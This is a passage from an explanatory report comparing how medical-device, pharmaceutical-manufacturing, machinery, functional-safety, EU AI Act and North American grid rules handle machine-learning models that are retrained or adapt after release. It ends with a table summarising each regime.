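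The UK is in a similar position. Its regulator, the MHRA, supports PCCPs, but they are not yet a formal part of device law, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* describes draft regulations that would introduce them for software. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, and the MHRA opened a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulation on real products. This phase will concentrate on monitoring devices after their release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

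### Models that hospitals build themselves

Hospitals also develop their own models. European law does not require a conformity assessment for a device that a hospital makes for its own use, provided that no equivalent product is on the market and the hospital does not sell or transfer the device. Retraining such a model should therefore not trigger an outside review either.

The Commission's proposal would loosen these conditions. Hospitals could pass a device to other health institutions if public health, patient safety or patient health justified it. If an equivalent commercial product appeared, they could keep using their own for ten years. A draft report in the European Parliament would go further and remove the duty to publish a declaration about each device.

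These changes would give hospitals more reason to invest in models fitted to their own patients, and would let them respond quickly to drift. Freyer and colleagues, who include an employee of the device maker Philips, support that aim but consider the safeguards weak. Almost any medical software serves "patient health", and a developer can make its software differ from commercial products by adding a feature. A company might also supply software that a hospital puts into service under the hospital's own responsibility, so the software reaches patients without the assessment a commercial product needs.

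The exemption makes sense if the hospital can do the work that an outside reviewer would otherwise check. Many hospitals can't, because they have too few cases. Sharing a model between hospitals would provide more cases, but the model's alarm threshold may not suit another hospital. A reasonable rule would let hospitals retrain and share their models if each receiving hospital tests the model on its own patients and someone publishes which version each hospital uses.

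### Generative AI

Plans are much harder to write for generative AI, such as a language model that summarises a patient's record. FDA officials said in the 2025 webinar that the guidance applies to such devices but contains no specific recommendations for them. A risk model either raises an alarm or does not, so a company can count its mistakes before and after an update. Mistakes in summaries are harder to count, because two summaries of the same record can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable, or differ only in one word that changes whether the patient is said to be allergic to a drug. Usama and Qadir found that even an unchanged model's answers can vary.

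The maker of such a device may also build it on another company's language model and have little control over when that model changes. A plan could require the maker to keep using one version until its replacement has passed a fixed set of clinical tests, but this works only if the supplier keeps the old version available.

Regulators are still working out their approach. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes how NHS England tried out the idea of a PCCP on a language-model tool in a virtual test environment. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials are discussing frameworks better suited to generative products.

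### Do plans allow adaptation or only faster retraining?

*Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that traditional approval wrongly assumes a device will not change, and that these plans let makers improve models with real-world data without repeated approval. The hospital evidence for recalibration gives this argument some support, because a company can describe recalibration precisely, test it and set limits on it, as a plan requires.

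Freyer and colleagues reply that plans cover only changes the maker can anticipate when it applies, and makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate them. Plans do not allow a model to keep adapting in open-ended ways as it learns from new data. They also think US experience suggests that a plan can be only as flexible as the regulator will accept.

The objection about anticipation is partly right. A plan has to specify the change to the model in advance, but not the event that makes it necessary. The example plan allows retraining on the same inputs for any reason, so it would have covered an update during an unforeseen pandemic. It would not have covered adding the result of a new virus test as an input, which might have been the most useful change.

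An approved plan also saves only the time the regulator's review would take. Suppose that after a sudden change, outcomes take 30 days to arrive, detecting the change takes another 20, building and testing a new version takes 60, and the review takes 120. The plan cuts the total delay from 230 days to 110. That is a large improvement for a model that can wait four months, but it does nothing for patients in the first weeks of an epidemic. If the model drifts as slowly as EuroSCORE, by about a third of a percentage point a year, saving 120 days reduces the error by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the main benefit is less paperwork.

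For most hospital models, then, a PCCP is a faster form of periodic retraining, and continuous learning would often gain little over it because outcomes arrive slowly. A plan could go further by allowing small automatic corrections within fixed limits, which the FDA's guidance permits in principle. That would suit devices with quick and trustworthy feedback, such as a glucose sensor. A sepsis model whose alarms change both the treatment and the recorded diagnosis would need better evidence about what its feedback means before anyone let it update itself.

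## What the rules for plants, machinery and grids say about changing models

No single regulator covers factories and power grids the way the FDA covers medical devices. Medicines inspectors oversee drug factories, product-safety law applies to machine builders, and North American grid operators follow reliability standards whose rules on software changes mainly concern cybersecurity. These sets of rules can be compared by whether a model may learn in use, who approves a change, what evidence approval requires, and what triggers a new assessment.

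### Medicines manufacturing: the draft Annex 22

Drug factories must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines of consistent quality. On 7 July 2025 the EU and PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI, with comments due by 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025).

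PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* on good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static models, whose parameters stay fixed, and states that models that keep learning during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The models must also be deterministic, so that identical inputs give identical outputs.

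A model can be static without being deterministic, and the reverse is also possible. A language model with fixed weights is static, but it may word its answer differently each time. A soft sensor with a running offset uses deterministic arithmetic, but it is dynamic because each laboratory result changes the offset. On a plain reading, the draft therefore rules out running offsets, one of the oldest and simplest corrections in process control, whenever the estimate directly affects product quality. A factory could probably still adjust the offset by hand as a documented change, but could not let the software adjust it after every sample.

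Retraining remains possible. Before the model is tested, an expert in the process sets acceptance criteria, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. For example, if human inspectors find 95% of cracked glass vials, a camera system that replaces them must find at least 95%, so the factory has to measure the inspectors first. The test data must cover rare defects and include enough cases in each subgroup. The factory also records how often it has used the test data. Staff who have seen the data should not help train the same model or, where that is impossible, should work on it only alongside a colleague who has not seen them.

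The factory has to consider a retest after any change to the model, the computer system, the process or the objects the model examines, even a change of glass supplier. If it decides not to retest, it has to fully justify that decision. The factory must also monitor the model's performance and any drift in its inputs.

The bar on learning models may be lifted. *Good manufacturing practice*, a notice from the European Medicines Agency, reports that the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing technologies such as generative AI. The agency held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with the first day open and the second closed for the group drafting the annex. The agency asked how manufacturers could validate adaptive models, how safeguards could stay effective when a model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight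 would be enough.

The workshop did not amend the draft, according to Scilife, which sells quality-management software. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) reports that the annex had still not been adopted on 5 August 2026. A factory planning a new system should therefore expect the prohibition but not treat it as final. The agency says the workshop's aim was a risk-based approach to generative AI, so any relaxation may help language models before it helps self-correcting sensors.

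### Machinery that changes its own behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update by AREA (2026), a trade association for refrigeration and air-conditioning contractors.

This regulation allows machines to learn only within limits. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A control system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that works with some autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

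A factory robot that carries parts could therefore learn faster routes between workstations, but if its risk assessment requires it to stay half a metre from people, it could not learn to pass closer. The regulation allows the bounded adaptation described earlier for controllers, provided someone sets the bounds before the machine goes into service.

The machine must be able to log interventions and new versions of its safety software and keep these records for five years. Self-evolving systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year. When a model changes its own parameters, no one uploads a new version, so a sensible manufacturer would log those changes too.

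The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess, two of which involve machine learning. One is safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The other is machinery with such a system built in, unless the safety component has already passed an assessment as a separate product. The other four are conventional equipment such as vehicle lifts.

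It is unclear whether a locked neural network counts as self-evolving. The regulation's introductory text excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A network trained to spot a hand near a blade and then locked can no longer learn, but it acquired its behaviour from data rather than written rules. Intertek (2025), a testing company, notes that the regulation has no explicit technical definition of the term and argues that it covers more than many technologists might assume. Working groups are reviewing official guidance on AI safety functions and substantial modification, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. If locked networks do count, manufacturers will still need an outside assessment for them.

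A later change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment. That could be the factory, if its own engineers retrain the robot's safety model. The manufacturer's original risk assessment must cover foreseen software updates and any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour. Planned retraining can therefore avoid a new assessment, somewhat as it can under a PCCP, but the regulation has no separate procedure for authorising the plan.

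### Functional safety when the weights change

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly, such as a valve that shuts off fuel when pressure gets too high. The main international standard, IEC 61508, is the basis for many industry standards and defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). At SIL 2, a safety function that rarely has to act must work more than 99% of the times it is needed.

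Before modifying an assessed safety function, engineers must analyse how the change could affect safety. Once the change is authorised, they return to the earliest development stage it affects and repeat the work from there, including the tests. The standard counts data as software, so new weights are a software modification even if no code changes. At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition also strongly advises against using AI to correct faults and against letting software reconfigure itself while it runs. Engineers may still do either, but they have to justify their choice.

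Showing with 95% confidence that a function meets the SIL 2 limit takes about 300 independent demands without a failure, by the same arithmetic used earlier for failure rates. If the model's weights change, engineers have to start the count again unless they can show that the old tests still apply.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, classifies systems that use AI by how closely the AI is involved in the safety function and by whether existing methods can show that the technology is safe enough. The report sets no requirements.

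Plants usually avoid the problem by keeping the learned model outside the safety function, as the Yokkaichi chemical plant did. But a change to the controller can still undermine the safety calculation. Suppose an interlock fails once in 200 demands, and the old controller lets the reactor reach the interlock's limit once in ten years. The interlock then fails when needed about once in 2,000 years. If an updated controller saves energy by running closer to the limit and triggers the interlock once a year, the interlock fails when needed about once in 200 years, ten times as often, although nobody has changed the interlock itself. A plant should count how often each new version triggers its safety systems, and review the safety case if the rate rises.

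### The EU AI Act and the grid

The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that the list does not cover every AI system in that sector.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026 and clarified what a safety component is. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines that purpose. Systems meant only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience do not fulfil a safety function.

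The definition probably covers software that disconnects some customers to prevent a voltage collapse, but not software that finds the cheapest mix of power stations. Demand forecasts are harder to classify. They are usually made for planning, but the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and a badly wrong forecast in a cold spell could contribute to power cuts. Forecasters who review each forecast and operators who hold spare generation make that much less likely, which is a reasonable argument for excluding ordinary forecasts.

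High-risk systems may keep learning after release. Three of the Act's provisions deal with the consequences:

- Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. It is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose.
- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.
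- Article 15(4) requires providers of such systems to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops.

For example, the maker of the load-disconnection software could document in advance that each grid operator's copy may move its voltage threshold by up to 1% after a replay of recent faults. An adjustment within that range would not trigger a new assessment. Replacing the model with one that also controls batteries probably would, because that changes the software's purpose.

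Feedback loops can arise on a grid because some customers react to forecasts. Suppose a forecast of very high evening demand raises expected prices, and cryptocurrency mines respond by switching off 500 MW of load. Recorded demand is then 500 MW below the forecast, and a model that learns from this difference will predict less next time. If the lower forecast keeps prices down, the mines will stay on, and demand will be 500 MW higher than predicted. The operator can correct for this by recording how much load switched off in response to prices and adding it back to recorded demand before the model learns, which is similar to recording treatment in a hospital.

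No outside body normally reviews these choices on a grid, because providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure do the conformity assessment themselves. In *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, Khan and Saeed (2026) explain that under Article 25 a company that substantially modifies a system takes on the provider's obligations. They write about hospitals, but the article also covers other high-risk systems, including a grid operator's retrained copy of purchased software. They also warn that a supplier can retrain an underlying general-purpose model and change a system's behaviour without the user doing anything. A grid operator should therefore require notice of such changes in its contract.

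The requirements for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

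Under this exemption, an operator whose system goes into service in November 2027 can avoid the new requirements by leaving the design alone, even if drift has made a redesign desirable. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining the same model on new data is a significant change in design. Routine retraining seems unlikely to count, but a cautious company might postpone even that.

The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The list of provisions to carry over includes the one on feedback loops but not Article 43(4), so how planned changes are treated will depend mainly on the Machinery Regulation's own rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will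 depend on the exact content of the Commission's acts.

### North American grids: are new weights a configuration change?

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, but its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations is guidance. The paper leaves the final decision to human operators and does not require anyone to test or approve a new version of a model.

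The binding rule closest to the subject is CIP-010, a cybersecurity standard. Version 4 requires a utility to keep a baseline record of each important control system's operating system or firmware, installed software with version numbers, custom software, open network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change from this baseline and check that it does not weaken the required security controls. For systems with the highest potential impact, the utility must also test the change first where feasible.

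The standard does not mention model weights. If a supplier delivers them in a new software version, the version number changes and the rule clearly applies. If the weights are in a data file that the same program reads each morning, the utility could argue that nothing on the baseline has changed. HSI's *AI in the Control Room* takes the stricter view that each model change needs documentation, tests and approval like any other system change. This is advice from a company's own blog, not settled law, and the post cites no ruling. HSI also acknowledges that the cybersecurity standards were not written for systems that learn or update often.

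Requiring approval for every change to a model is sensible for retraining but would not work for continual adaptation. A Kalman filter that updates every half hour changes its coefficients 17,520 times a year, too many for a committee to approve each one. A utility could treat the updating rule and its limits as the configuration, and the coefficients as operating data, like meter readings.

Even where CIP-010 applies, a utility satisfies it by showing that security controls work, so a new version of a model could pass every check and forecast demand worse than the old one. The cybersecurity standards also concentrate on systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, so a day-ahead forecasting model may fall outside them. The utility therefore needs its own test of accuracy, such as the 44-day comparison described earlier.

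*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) proposes a different dividing line, between generative AI and machine learning. It comes from a working group of control-system suppliers and other experts convened by the International Society of Automation, but is not the society's official position. The paper argues that generative AI should never control high-consequence equipment autonomously, because the same input can produce different actions. It considers machine learning more acceptable because its algorithms can be deterministic, even when they adjust with use.

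Determinism is too weak a test for a model that learns. A deterministic model can be consistently wrong, and its answer to the same input can change after an update. The briefing also describes a better safeguard from older digital control systems. Engineers enclosed complex equipment in a simple logic device that they could test completely. This is similar to the runtime monitor and fallback of a Simplex controller, and it works even when the equipment inside changes.

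### Security guidance for industrial control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is voluntary guidance that covers power grids, water works and factories. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

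The agencies list drift among the risks to safety and availability, give altered production processes as one cause, and advise operators to keep refining models with new data. They want a new model to pass tests on separate equipment before it reaches the live plant. They also want operators to keep a known good state they can restore, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI.

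They are more cautious about models that act on equipment directly, because problems can escalate before an operator notices. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a person involved, and adding points where a person can intervene when AI updates control logic. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". These recommendations suit slow processes better than the millisecond decisions that protect a grid.

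The agencies recommend designs that push data out of the control network without giving outside systems lasting access to that network. A company can then train a model elsewhere on fresh data, but frequent updates are harder because each new version has to come back in through a controlled path, which adds to the pipeline time L. A small correction calculated inside the control network avoids this delay, which is another advantage of adapting an offset rather than the whole model.

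CISA and its partners also warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that current technical standards for AI mostly suit ordinary IT. They advise buyers to ask for control over when AI features are on, and for notice if a supplier finds signs that its AI could give improper advice or act inappropriately.

### Should regulators require models to stay frozen?

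Inspectors have reason to prefer frozen models because they are easier to test than models that keep changing, and because unauthorised changes to them are easier to detect. A factory can record a digital fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This is a simple way to meet the draft Annex 22's requirement to detect unauthorised changes. If a model updates itself after every measurement, its fingerprint changes each time, so the check cannot distinguish learning from tampering.

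A frozen model can become unsafe too. If the lamp above the vial camera dims, a model that used to miss 30 of every 1,000 cracked vials might miss 100, even though its fingerprint hasn't changed. The draft annex deals with this through monitoring, and uses changed lighting as an example. This works because the factory can hold back the batch and have people inspect the vials until a new version of the model passes its tests.

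A grid operator has no such option, since electricity has to match demand at every moment. A bar on learning is therefore easier to justify for medicines than for demand forecasts. Even in a drug factory, though, it is harder to justify for small corrections. If the updating rule is deterministic and the factory logs every laboratory result, an inspector can replay the log from the approved version and check that it produces today's offset. This would reveal tampering with the offset almost as reliably as a fingerprint does, but it would not reveal a false laboratory result. The drafters could reasonably permit corrections that a factory can replay and keeps within a tested limit, while still barring models that rewrite thousands of weights.

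The table compares the regimes as they apply to plants, machinery and grids.

| Regime and status | May the model learn in use? | Who approves a change? | On what evidence? | What triggers a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 (unadopted in August 2026) | Not in critical uses | The medicines manufacturer | Tests on independent data against criteria set beforehand | Any change to the model, system, process or objects examined requires a decision on retesting |
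| EU Machinery Regulation (applies from 20 January 2027) | Yes, within safety limits set beforehand | The manufacturer, with an outside body for self-evolving safety functions | A risk assessment that covers planned updates and learning | An unplanned change that raises risk and needs significant new protection |
| IEC 61508 (technical standard) | Strongly discouraged at SIL 2 and above | Those responsible for the safety function | An impact analysis and repeated tests | Any modification of the safety function, including new weights |
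| EU AI Act, for grid safety components (from 2 December 2027) | Yes, if the provider controls feedback loops | The provider | Its own conformity assessment and documentation of planned changes | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose |
| NERC white paper (2024 guidance) | No binding rule | Operators keep the final decision | No binding requirement | No binding trigger |
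| CIP-010 (binding on covered North American grid systems) | No explicit rule | The utility | Checks that security controls still work | A change from the recorded baseline, which may or may not include new weights |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | Yes, with caution where AI controls equipment | The owner or operator | Tests outside the live plant, then monitoring | Drift, or results below the operator's thresholds |
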